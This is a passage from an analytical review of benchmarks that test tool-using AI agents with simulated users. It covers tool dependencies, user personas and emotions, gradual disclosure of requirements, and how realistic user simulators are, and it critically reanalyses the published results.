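GPT-5 succeeded far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though their error rates were almost the same. Qwen3-32B made faulty calls more often than Qwen3-14B but did no worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an even clearer case. Only 0.51% of its calls were faulty, but it missed the top 10% of plans in 43% of tasks. Even at 30 calls per task, the formula above implies that about 86% of its runs would contain no faulty call. Faulty calls therefore can't explain most of its failures, especially since an agent can often correct a call that returns an error.

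Faulty tool calls matter more for weak models. Qin and colleagues consider them a main reason for low feasibility rates, because an agent that can't query the database can't put together a valid trip.

### A phone that only the customer can touch

In the telecom part of τ²-Bench, both the agent and the simulated customer have tools, an arrangement called dual control. The agent's 13 tools mainly read and change the company's records of customers, phone lines and plans. Half of the customer's 30 tools read the state of a mock phone, and the other half change it. Some tools in one set depend on tools in the other. For example, the agent has to enable roaming on the customer's line before the phone can use a foreign network.

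Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). A decision process describes a sequence of actions in a situation that each action can change. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and here the state includes the full conversation. "Partially observable" means no participant sees the whole state, and "decentralised" means more than one participant makes decisions, each with different information.

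In the telecom tasks, the state consists of the company's records, the phone's condition and everything that has happened so far. The agent has its own tools, and the customer has the phone's. Each sees the other's messages and the results of their own tools. They act one at a time, by sending a message or calling a tool. Success depends on the final state, regardless of who changed it.

The customer is meant to be a non-expert. The phone's tools return short, readable text, and the simulator's instructions allow it to call a tool only when the agent has asked for that action. If the agent asks for several actions at once, the simulator should reply that it can do only one at a time.

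Barres and colleagues print one task in full. A customer, John Smith, reports that his phone has shown "No Service" for a few hours. The phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card isn't seated properly. The agent looks up his account by phone number and asks him whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The simulator playing Smith calls its network status tool, which reports both faults. But the simulator tells the agent only that airplane mode is on and that there are no bars, which is all the agent asked about.

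The agent therefore asks him to turn off airplane mode, which doesn't restore the signal. It then asks about the SIM card, and he reports that the phone doesn't recognise it. At the agent's request, he takes the card out and puts it back in, which restores the signal and completes the task. In another run of the same task, where the agent controls the phone's tools itself, a single call shows both faults. The conversation adds work because the agent has only the information the customer chooses to report.

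### Service first, then data, then picture messages

The telecom customers have three kinds of complaint: no service, faulty mobile data and picture messages (MMS) that won't send. Mobile data can't work without service, and a customer whose picture messages fail may have problems with both. The agent may therefore have to restore service and then fix mobile data before it deals with the messages.

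| Complaint | Tasks | Average number of actions needed | Most actions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Mobile data | 36 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Picture messages | 49 | 6.0 | 12 |

Barres and colleagues found that failures were concentrated among the complaints about data and picture messages, and suggest that agents struggle with multi-step reasoning. But these tasks also need more actions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty comes from the order of the repairs. Measuring that would require tasks with the same number of faults, including some tasks where the agent could fix the faults in any order.

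Shen and colleagues criticise τ²-Bench because a single user request often takes fewer than three tool calls. This can be true even of the picture-message tasks, since the customer carries out one action at a time. But even when each turn is easy, an agent can lose track of which faults it has already ruled out.

### How much harder does the customer make it?

In the original tests, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. The gap was smaller for some other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks, about the same as its airline score, and even GPT-4.1 mini did better than GPT-4.1 in telecom. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones have long replaced them, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments that changed one part of the test at a time are still useful.

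In the no-user mode, the agent gets a written ticket that describes the problem and the conditions for success, and it controls all the tools, including those on the phone. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower in the normal mode than in this one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a more critical bottleneck than pure reasoning.

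The numbers don't fully support the comparison with reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the normal mode, which implies that it solved about 52% and failed 48% without a user. Adding the customer raised its failure rate by only 18 points. o4-mini solved 42% in the normal mode and failed 33% without a user, so the customer added 25 points. The customer's effect may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the ticket also states the problem more clearly than a customer would.

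In the oracle-plan mode, the agent still works with the customer but gets the list of tool calls that solve the problem, including those the customer must make. It then only has to carry out the solution with the customer. Both models did better than in the normal mode, and o4-mini gained more. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed policy, with a workflow for each kind of problem. This helped slightly in the normal and no-user modes but lowered success in the oracle-plan mode. They suspect the extra instructions confused agents that already had the solution.

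In the normal mode, success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The no-user mode raised success by 30 to 40 percentage points on shorter tasks but by less than 20 on longer ones. The agents must therefore have failed at least about four-fifths of the longest tasks even without a user, so long chains of dependent actions were hard in themselves for these models.

### Settings, graphs and valid orders

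ToolSandbox, VitaBench and WildToolBench, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built, create dependencies in different ways.

| Benchmark | Tools | Source of the dependencies | How the grader checks a run | Best original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 34 | Phone settings that block other tools | Compares it with milestones in a required order | GPT-4o: average score of 73.0 out of 100 |
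| VitaBench | 66 | Conditions in the tools' descriptions | A language model goes through a checklist | o3: 30.0% of tasks that span several domains |
| WildToolBench | About 1,600 | Links that human experts labelled | Matches each call against all valid orders | Gemini 2.0 Thinking: 14.5% of dialogues fully correct |

Singh and colleagues list only 618 tools for WildToolBench. They may have counted just the tools that appear in its tasks, while Yu and colleagues give the size of the whole collection.

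In ToolSandbox, by Lu and colleagues at Apple, whether a tool works can depend on the phone's settings. Sending a message requires cellular service, looking up a share price requires wifi, and finding the current position requires location services. The agent can't turn on any of these while the phone is in low battery mode. So when a user asks only to send a text, the agent may have to turn off low battery mode, turn on cellular service and then try the message again.

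The grader checks for milestones, events that must happen during the run. If the task is to send a text message while cellular service is off, the service must come on and the agent must look up the right contact, in either order. The agent may call the messaging tool only after both, and the message must end up in the phone's records. Each milestone gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the run matches it. The run's score is the average across milestones, using the best match that respects the required order. Some tasks also have "minefields", events that reduce the whole score to zero. For example, an agent that has no way to get the current time must not call the tool that calculates time differences, because it would have to invent an argument.

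On tasks with state dependencies, some larger models did worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Sonnet 84.5. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models often made several calls at once even when one depended on another, such as sending a message while still turning on the service it needs. But GPT-4o, the best model overall, scored 84.0, so a more capable model doesn't always do worse on these tasks. In τ-bench, an agent that follows the policy avoids this mistake because it may make only one tool call at a time.

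State dependencies weren't the hardest part of the test for GPT-4o, which scored 80.1 on all tasks with several tool calls but only 42.0 on tasks that were impossible with the available tools. The 80.1 may understate the difficulty, though, because the scoring gives partial credit and ignores efficiency. Lu and colleagues observed that models facing two nested dependencies often lost track of the problem they were fixing and repeated calls that had already failed.

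**VitaBench.** The *VitaBench* team draws its tools as a graph, with an arrow between two tools if one depends on the other. Each tool's description states what must be true before the call and what will be true afterwards. The team measures how closely connected the tools are by density, the share of all possible arrows that exist:

density = arrows / (tools × (tools − 1))

For the 38 travel tools, this is 309 / (38 × 37), or 22%. The team compares these figures with the average success rate of all the models it tested and with the number of "reasoning points" in a task, the places where the agent has to work something out.

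| Domain | Tools | Arrows | Density | Reasoning points per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and other local services | 24 | 68 | 12.3% | 5.6 | 42.1% |
| Delivery | 20 | 50 | 13.2% | 7.4 | 38.0% |
| Travel | 38 | 309 | 22.0% | 9.7 | 20.7% |
| Several domains together | 66 | 512 | 11.2% | 10.3 | 16.2% |

(The last density should be 11.9%, going by the team's own formula.)

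The team concludes that tool complexity correlates strongly with difficulty. The two settings with the most arrows have the lowest success rates, but four settings are too few to show why. Difficulty rises with the number of reasoning points across all four settings, but not consistently with the number of tools or arrows, or with density. Delivery is harder than local services despite having fewer tools and arrows, and the tasks across several domains are hardest although their tools have the lowest density. The dependencies probably contribute to difficulty, but these data don't separate their effect from that of the amount of reasoning.

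An analysis of Claude Opus 4.1's failures has a similar limitation. The team examined 76 requirements that the model failed to meet in tasks across several domains, and attributed 47 to reasoning, 16 to tool use, 6 to the way the agent handled the dialogue and 7 to the simulated user. Tool errors included wrong arguments and failure to recover from an unsuccessful call, which agents mostly repeated instead of trying something else. But a choice that limits later ones, such as a flight that rules out the only suitable hotel, would most likely count as a reasoning error, so the 16 tool errors probably don't include every failure that involved dependent tools.

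For **WildToolBench**, Yu and colleagues wrote 256 dialogues modelled on real user logs, each with four tasks. Human experts labelled which tool calls depend on which others, and a program lists every order that respects those dependencies. If a user wants a packing list for a trip to Oslo and Rome, for example, the agent has to check the weather in both cities before it writes the list. It can check Oslo first, Rome first or both at once, so there are three valid orders. Checking both at once takes the fewest steps, and Yu and colleagues report separately how often an agent finds an order with the fewest steps.

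Claude Sonnet 4 completed 55% of the tasks with independent calls, 31% of those with calls that had to be made in sequence and 25% of those that mixed the two. No other model in the main comparison did better on the mixed tasks. The rates for sequential tasks are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so there seem to have been only 16 such tasks. If so, GPT-5's lead over Claude on them, 37.5% to 31.25%, is a single task.

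Yu and colleagues emphasise that none of the 57 models got more than 15% of dialogues completely right. This figure is low mainly because all four tasks in a dialogue have to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Thinking, the best model, completed 61% of individual tasks. The results also make it possible to check the independence assumption, by multiplying a model's success rates on the four tasks and comparing the product with the share of dialogues it got completely right:

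| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Product | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1% | 63.7% | 52.0% | 50.4% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1% | 57.8% | 52.7% | 44.5% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 45.7% | 8.4% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4 | 63.7% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 41.4% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 5.9% |

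The actual share is higher than the product for every model, probably because some dialogues are easier than others, so successes cluster. Still, the assumption of independence is fairly accurate here, except for Grok 4. All five models did much worse on the fourth task than on the first, so it is inaccurate to assume that every step is equally hard. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to later tasks relying more on earlier parts of the conversation.

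GPT-5's low score on WildToolBench may partly reflect the grading. The grader stops matching at the first call that fits none of the valid orders, and redundant calls made up 32% of GPT-5's errors, the largest share of any model in the main comparison. In COMPASS, GPT-5 did well partly because it searched more than weaker models, and in τ-bench an unnecessary look-up doesn't lower the score unless the agent runs out of steps. An agent that often makes extra checks can therefore do well on those two benchmarks and badly on WildToolBench.

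## How varied are the simulated users, and does the variation change scores?

Two customers who want the same thing can behave differently. One may be curt or anxious, which is a behaviour attribute, and the other may change the request three times, which adds to behavioural diversity. Most papers that vary behaviour attributes or behavioural diversity report that agents do worse with the more difficult users.

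The comparison is only fair if both kinds of user bring the same tasks. If the anxious customers get longer tasks, agents will do worse with them even if the anxiety makes no difference. Several published results have this weakness.

### The office administrator and the librarian

Barres and colleagues wrote two personas, short descriptions of who the user is, for the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench. The "Easy" persona is a friendly, patient 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills who checks that each instruction was clear and gives detailed feedback on it. The "Hard" persona is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, interrupts with anxious questions and shares information only when asked. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 114 tasks one of these personas or none.

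All four agents tended to do better with the office administrator than with the librarian. When the simulated user had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse. Barres and colleagues conclude that developers should test their systems with well-defined personas before deployment. But the office administrator may just be unusually helpful. A customer who confirms every step and describes the result saves the agent a lot of questions, and a simulator without a persona isn't told to do this.

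The evidence is weak either way, because no task was run with more than one persona. Each group has about 38 tasks, so a gap of ten percentage points is only about four tasks. The tasks need between one and twelve actions, and agents solved almost none of those that needed more than seven. A gap could therefore appear just because one group had a few more long tasks than another. The agreement between the four agents doesn't rule this out, since they were all tested with the same assignment of personas to tasks.

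The two personas also differ in knowledge, mood and openness at once, so even if the score gap between them were reliable, a developer couldn't tell which of the three caused it.

### Nine styles of conversation

COMPASS has 108 personas, which combine four traits: how fast users disclose their requirements, how they talk, how carefully they check proposals and how far they trust the agent. Users talk in one of nine styles, such as polite, rude, formal or casual. Qin and colleagues calculated each agent's success rate separately for each style, counting a plan in the top 5% as a success. They divided the standard deviation of the nine rates by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. A low value means the agent does about equally well with every style.

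The values ran from 12.9% for GPT-5 to 43.1% for Qwen3-8B, and Qin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is the most consistent across styles. But nine success rates will differ somewhat even if style has no effect. If an agent succeeds in a share p of all tasks, and each style covers n tasks, chance alone produces a coefficient of about

√((1 − p) / (p × n))

Dividing the 281 tasks by nine styles gives about 31 tasks per style (n ≈ 31). The last column below shows the formula's result, using each agent's average success rate with trusting and suspicious users as p.

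| Agent | Success rate | Reported variation across styles | Variation expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 13% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 30% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18% | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 43% | 43% |

Chance could explain nearly all of the variation. GPT-5 looks consistent mainly because it succeeds more often, which makes the denominator larger. The calculation assumes one conversation per task and an even spread across the styles. More conversations per task would lower the variation expected by chance, but the significance tests in the same study imply samples no larger than this. Style may have a real effect, but these figures are not evidence of it.

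Trust made no clear difference either. Suspicious users ask the agent to double-check its recommendation, without telling it anything new. Claude Opus 4 had the largest gap, scoring 44.1% with suspicious users and 37.8% with trusting ones. If trust had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur 38% of the time. Judging from the reported probabilities, each group had only about 80 to 100 conversations, so the test could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

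A better design keeps the task and changes only the user. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with τ-Trait, an extension of τ-bench. Its simulated users have traits such as impatience and confusion, which the team controls by adjusting the simulator's internal activations instead of its written instructions. The success rates of leading models fell by 2% to 30%. This is better evidence that a user's manner matters, though the effect evidently depends a lot on the model and the trait. Li and colleagues' healthcare users, who kept pressing for an exception, had a larger effect, but they differed in what they did as well as in how they sounded.

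### Customers with feelings

τ-Emotion-Bench, from October 2026, has the most elaborate scheme for attributes. Singh and colleagues use 22 emotions in five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. They combine each emotion with three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which makes 22 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 594 conditions.

For each task, a language model describes how the customer would probably feel, and a classifier matches that description to the closest condition. The simulator then gets a written instruction instead of a label. In one telecom task, the customer wants to add a new phone to an account and open a support ticket. The instruction makes the customer anxious, hurried, factual and sceptical, so the first message asks for the phone and tells the agent to be quick. The emotion stays the same throughout, but the customer can react to what the agent does.

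These customers can also end the conversation because they are too dissatisfied to continue, which the simulator signals with a different marker from the usual stop marker. If it sends this marker before the task is complete, the run fails, even if the agent would have solved the problem two messages later. An agent therefore takes a risk when it asks for information it could have looked up.

Singh and colleagues ran every task three times with each of two user simulators, with these results for two of the strongest agents:

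| Agent | Average success, user played by Qwen3-235B | Average success, user played by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 77.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.9% | 78.6% |

The agents were also inconsistent across trials. When Qwen3-235B played the customer, no agent did better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved only 32.2% of the tasks in all three trials. When GLM-5.2 played the customer, GLM-5.3 solved 66.5% in all three.

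The published results don't show whether emotional users lower agents' scores, because they cover only the emotional version of each task. Each task also has a neutral version meant for this comparison. The paper presents the low scores as a sign that agents are fragile when users are emotional, but agents also fail many tasks with calm users. No task appears with several emotions either, so comparing angry customers with happy ones would partly mean comparing different businesses. All the basketball tasks, for example, come from one emotion family.

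In this experiment, GLM-5.3's score rose by 27 points when a different model played the customer, with the same tasks and emotional instructions. In the shop domain, the share of tasks it solved in all three trials rose from 45.7% to 94.3%. The top two agents also changed places. GLM-5.3 came out ahead when the closely related GLM-5.2 played the customer, but the lead is too small to show that agents do better with simulated users from their own model family.

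The failures were mostly familiar. A language model sorted the mistakes of eight agents, and the most common was misreading the request or a tool's result, at 15.9%. Actions in the wrong order and wrong arguments in tool calls came next. Ignoring the customer's need for reassurance made up less than 1.7% of mistakes in every domain. Empathetic replies tended to come with more follow-up questions and, when the customer was in a good mood, with lower success. This is only a correlation, and agents may also ask more questions when a task is going badly.

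In a separate set of 7,048 runs that the team collected for training, a dissatisfied customer ended 526 (7%) before the task was complete. The rate of these walkouts varied from 0.4% in the restaurant domain to 29% in the school domain. Frustrated customers made up 13.7% of the walkouts and 9.1% of the other failures, so frustration seems to affect when a simulated customer gives up. Excitement was still the most common emotion among those who left, because the data contain so many excited customers.

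### Travellers who change their minds

In TRIP-Bench, Shen and colleagues put more weight on what users do and distinguish nine behaviours. The first four examples below come from the paper's sample dialogue about planning a four-day trip from Fuzhou to Wuxi, and the other five are invented.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Adding a requirement | The traveller is bringing a dog, so the hotel must accept pets |
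| Changing a requirement | The hotel should be within 3 km of the centre, not 10 km |
| Withdrawing a requirement or going back to an earlier version | The ceramics museum isn't in the system, so the agent can forget it |
| Asking for an explanation | Why these trains? |
| Redirecting the task | Suzhou instead of Wuxi, with the same dates and budget |
| Merging plans | The hotel from the first plan with the sights from the second |
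| Revising part of the plan | A different restaurant on Saturday, and everything else as before |
| Reporting an error | The agent has planned a visit after closing time |
| Exploring | What could one do there if it rains? |

A message can combine several of these. In the sample dialogue, the traveller's second message drops two requirements, tightens a third and asks about the trains. The third message asks for a room without breakfast, and the fourth asks for at least one breakfast after all. Other requests don't change the plan, such as ruling out an airline for the return flight after the agent has chosen a train.

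The simulator can use at most four instructions per message, so it reveals requirements gradually. It must answer the agent's questions, but may say that it doesn't know or hasn't decided. Here too, the simulated user has behaviour attributes. If the agent tries to talk the user out of a requirement, the simulator must insist on it. If the agent repeats a question answered within the last three rounds, the simulator must show impatience and refuse to answer again.

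The tasks have three levels of difficulty. Easy tasks involve trips of two to five days with two to six requirements, and the user only adds, changes or withdraws requirements and points out errors. Medium tasks have seven to ten requirements, and the user also asks for explanations, revises details and explores ideas. Hard tasks have 11 to 14 requirements for trips of up to ten days. A lower score on the hard tasks could come from the longer trip, the larger number of requirements or the more demanding user.

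The hard tasks form four subsets of 50, each built around one kind of difficulty. The examples are again invented.

| Subset | What makes it hard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LIT (Long Interaction Task) | The user starts with fewer requirements and adds only a little in each message | First the cities and dates, then a room with a window, then breakfast, then a later train |
| FIT (Feasible–Infeasible Transition) | Two to four requirements become impossible to meet until the user takes a step back | The user raises the hotel requirement from four stars to five, but no five-star hotel fits the budget. The agent says so, and the user returns to four |
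| AIS (Ambiguous Intent Shifts) | The user is vague and gives details only if the agent asks or gets something wrong | "Somewhere central" turns out to mean within 3 km of the centre |
| PMR (Plan Merge Redirect) | The user switches between two similar trips, and may go back or merge them | One version has museums and the other has parks. The user finally wants the museums on the first day and the parks on the second |

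In FIT, the user may return to an earlier version of the request after the agent has declared the current one impossible, at another moment the simulator chooses, or at the end. The final set of requirements is meant to be feasible. The agent therefore has to recognise that a request can't be met, then restore the earlier version while keeping any other changes made since. In AIS, the simulator also uses five styles of interaction.

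### Strict and loose scoring

Shen and colleagues count three types of violation. F_feas is the number of broken feasibility rules, for example if the plan names a hotel that isn't in the database or leaves out a night's accommodation. F_sound counts lapses in sound planning, such as overlapping activities, a visit outside opening hours or the same restaurant twice. F_user counts broken user constraints. A plan passes if

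strict: F_feas = 0, F_sound = 0 and F_user = 0

loose: F_feas = 0, F_sound ≤ 2 and F_user ≤ 1

A plan might send the traveller on a pointless detour, repeat a restaurant and put them in a hotel 4 km from the centre instead of 3 km. Those are two planning lapses and one broken user constraint, so the plan passes the loose test but fails the strict one. If it also has no hotel for the second night, it fails both.

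The loose test is more lenient on easy tasks. A plan that breaks one of 14 user constraints still meets 93% of them, but an easy task can have only two constraints, so a plan can pass while breaking half of them.

GPT-5.2 had the highest overall scores when it could reason at length before answering (a setting called "thinking"). The table compares it with the runner-up, DeepSeek-V3.2, in the same setting.

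| Tasks | GPT-5.2, loose | GPT-5.2, strict | DeepSeek-V3.2, loose | DeepSeek-V3.2, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66% | 49% | 71% | 31% |
| Medium | 55% | 13% | 41% | 9% |
| Hard, LIT | 44% | 14% | 36% | 2% |
| Hard, FIT | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Hard, AIS | 20% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Hard, PMR | 36% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Overall | 45% | 18.5% | 40% | 10.5% |

(The text of the paper gives 18.5% as the best strict score on easy tasks, but this is GPT-5.2's overall score.)

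With thinking turned off, GPT-5.2 fell to 13.3% under loose scoring and 0.5% under strict scoring. These results are from February 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

No model passed any FIT or AIS task under strict scoring, although the paper mentions this only for FIT. With 16 model settings and 50 tasks per subset, that is 800 failures out of 800 in each.

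The lower scores on FIT, where users ask for the impossible, and AIS, where users are vague, may reflect both the users' behaviour and differences in the requirements. GPT-5.2's loose score is 44% on LIT but only 18% on FIT, which is consistent with an effect of user behaviour. Comparing the four subsets is fairer than comparing easy with hard, because they have similar numbers of requirements. But the requirements themselves differ, and another experiment in the paper suggests that this matters.

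### Everything at once, or bit by bit

Shen and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the tasks in a single message, with no conversation afterwards. In a third version, the conversation took place as usual but the user never reported errors. These are the loose scores, with the overall strict score in the last row:

| Tasks | Everything in one message | Several turns, user reports errors | Several turns, no error reports |
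|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79% | 71% | 68% |
| Medium | 53% | 41% | 32% |
| Hard, LIT | 30% | 36% | 25% |
| Hard, FIT | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Hard, AIS | 32% | 26% | 25% |
| Hard, PMR | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Overall, loose | 46.3% | 40.0% | 31.3% |
| Overall, strict | 10.0% | 10.8% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek did no better on FIT when it had every requirement from the start, and its strict scores on FIT and AIS were still zero. The trips themselves must have been hard to plan without a mistake, since the users' changes of mind can't be the main reason for this model's zeros.

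Comparing the first two columns understates how much scores drop when an agent learns the requirements gradually. In a conversation, the user can also point out mistakes, and an agent that gets everything in one message has no such help. Comparing the first column with the last is fairer, because neither agent gets error reports. The overall loose score falls from 46.3% to 31.3%, and the strict score halves. With error reports, the agent recovers more than half of the drop in the loose score and all of the drop in the strict score.

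Error reports helped most when the user's behaviour was most complicated. In PMR, where the agent has to keep two plans apart, none of DeepSeek's plans passed without error reports. Their benefit in practice depends on what users notice. The simulator's prompt lists the issues to report, but a real traveller may not notice that a museum closes an hour before the planned visit.

According to the paper's text, the multi-turn loose score is more than 20 points below the single-turn one on the two hardest subsets. In the table, however, the largest difference on a hard subset for ordinary conversations is 10 points (five tasks). Among the hard subsets, a gap of more than 20 points appears only for PMR without error reports.

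The type of constraint matters too. Scores were about ten points higher with single messages than with conversations on constraints that affect the whole trip, such as the order of the sights and their opening hours. Conversations did about as well or better on requirements that concern one item, such as a hotel's cancellation policy. This makes sense, because an agent can easily swap one hotel for another late in a conversation, but the swap changes every journey to and from the hotel.

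*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) isolates the effect of timing more cleanly. Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and maths problems, into pieces. They gave the model either the complete instruction or one piece per turn, and the user never changed, withdrew or corrected anything. Scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time.

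The team also gave the models all the pieces together in one message. Scores stayed close to those for the complete instruction, so the new wording didn't cause the loss. Most of the loss came from unreliability. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task grew a lot. The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then stuck to their early answer.

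The 39% is a relative figure. In TRIP-Bench, DeepSeek's score fell from 46.3% to 31.3%, a relative loss of 32%. The two results are similar in size, although the tasks have little in common.

COMPASS users differ in how quickly they disclose their requirements. Qin and colleagues grouped the conversations by how many turns the agent needed to learn all the requirements, and found that both open and commercial models succeeded less often when disclosure was slower. They see this as the same effect that Laban and colleagues found, now in realistic bookings, and it probably is in part. But the slower conversations may have had more requirements to disclose, and most agents did worse on tasks with many constraints. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same instructions in both conditions.

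Agents can make conversations long, as slow users do. In COMPASS, Gemini 2.5 Flash took far more turns than GPT-4o after the user had disclosed everything, though the two were similarly successful. The extra turns don't lower Gemini's COMPASS score, but the customers in τ-Emotion-Bench might have left before it finished.

### Users who only hint

In all the gradual-disclosure tests discussed so far except AIS, the user eventually says clearly what is needed. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), travellers start with an incomplete request and express their wishes indirectly. Someone who wants a direct flight might say only that they hate hanging around in airports. The agent has to notice the hint or ask a good question, and then choose among the options it finds with its tools.

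On average, the models' answers matched all of the user's preferences only 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The models date from mid-2025, so current ones may do better.

UserBench requires little tool use. Singh and colleagues list five tools for it and an average of 2.5 calls in the reference solution, the lowest figure in their table. This makes the result easier to interpret, because an agent that fails most likely didn't find out what the user wanted. In AIS, an agent that scores zero may have misunderstood the user, or it may equally have understood the user but planned a visit after closing time.

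Qin and colleagues point out that UserBench doesn't focus on how well an agent optimises once it knows the user's preferences. Their own benchmark doesn't test how well an agent uncovers those preferences, because its users volunteer every requirement and an agent can get full marks without asking anything.

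## Do simulated users behave like real people?

A user simulator can depart from its script, for example by ending the conversation before the agent has changed the order. It can also follow the script but act so unlike a customer that agents do better or worse with it than with people. Researchers can find departures from the script by reading transcripts, but to find out how realistic a simulator is, they have to replace it with people and compare the results.

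### Departures from the script

Barres and colleagues checked the simulator in all three τ²-Bench domains, using conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators read each conversation, compared the customer's messages with the simulator's guidelines and the customer's instruction, and looked for misused tools and unnatural replies. An error counted as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task.

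| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

(The caption of the original table says that telecom had no critical errors, but the table itself lists three.)

Most of the simulator's critical errors came from ending the conversation too early or leaving out part of the instruction. In one retail conversation, the simulator confirmed a change to an order and put the stop marker in the same message, so the agent never got to make the change. If Nora Lind's simulator had done this when it agreed to the exchange, her agent would have scored 0 without making a mistake. In an airline task, the simulator was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable, but it told the agent to look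 for other flights.

Because the simulator makes critical errors in 12% of retail conversations, even a perfect agent would pass only about 88% of trials. Its pass^4 would be about 60% (0.88^4) if the errors occurred at random. GPT-4.1 failed 26% of the retail tasks as the agent, so the simulator may have caused almost half of its failures. That estimate rests on only six conversations, but Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) report a similar share in *Lost in Simulation*. They read 45 failed conversations with simulated shop customers and attributed 40% of the failures to the simulated customer alone.

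Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the environment. The simulator can check on the mock phone whether airplane mode is on, so it doesn't have to invent an answer. The types of error support this explanation. The airline errors included 15 invented or misstated details and 11 omitted requirements, while in all eight telecom errors the simulator ended the conversation before the agent could transfer the customer to a human. The difference between 40% and 16% is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between six critical errors and three could be. The domains also differ in other ways, and Barres and colleagues did not test whether tools would reduce errors in the shop and airline domains.

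Shen and colleagues constrain TRIP-Bench's simulator through its prompt. The program that updates the prompt leaves out later changes of mind until they are due, and it switches the user's preferences at only a few points in the dialogue.

Qin and colleagues had an independent annotation service examine 198 of the COMPASS simulator's replies from 45 conversations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the replies averaged 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for how well they fitted the conversation. The annotators found that 6.1% of replies contained invented facts, 4.0% contained mistakes in disclosing requirements and 0.5% contained mistakes in checking the agent's proposal.

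These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones for τ²-Bench, because they are per reply and τ²-Bench's are per conversation. Together they amount to about 21 errors in 198 replies, or 11%. At an average of 4.4 replies per conversation, if errors were scattered at random, about 39% of conversations would contain at least one, which is close to the retail rate in τ²-Bench. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different things as errors, but it gives no reason to think that COMPASS's simulator is much more reliable.

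Stricter instructions can make a simulated user more consistent but less realistic. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), an agent plans a trip for several simulated people in a group chat. These users are not allowed to volunteer preferences, repeat themselves or chat idly, though people in real group chats do all three. The simulator also runs at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's wording varies least. Both choices make trials easier to compare.

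### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated user with people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States, who read the customer's instructions and then chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

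The people were much terser than GPT-4o, and 29.0% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People used polite expressions in 15.3% of their messages, while GPT-4o used them in 49.0%.

In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode. This produced an error, so the person tried a user name, and when asked which order they meant, wrote that they weren't sure. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same name and postcode in a full sentence, confirmed the return, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested moving on to adding the bags.

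The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" because they provide complete information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show annoyance.

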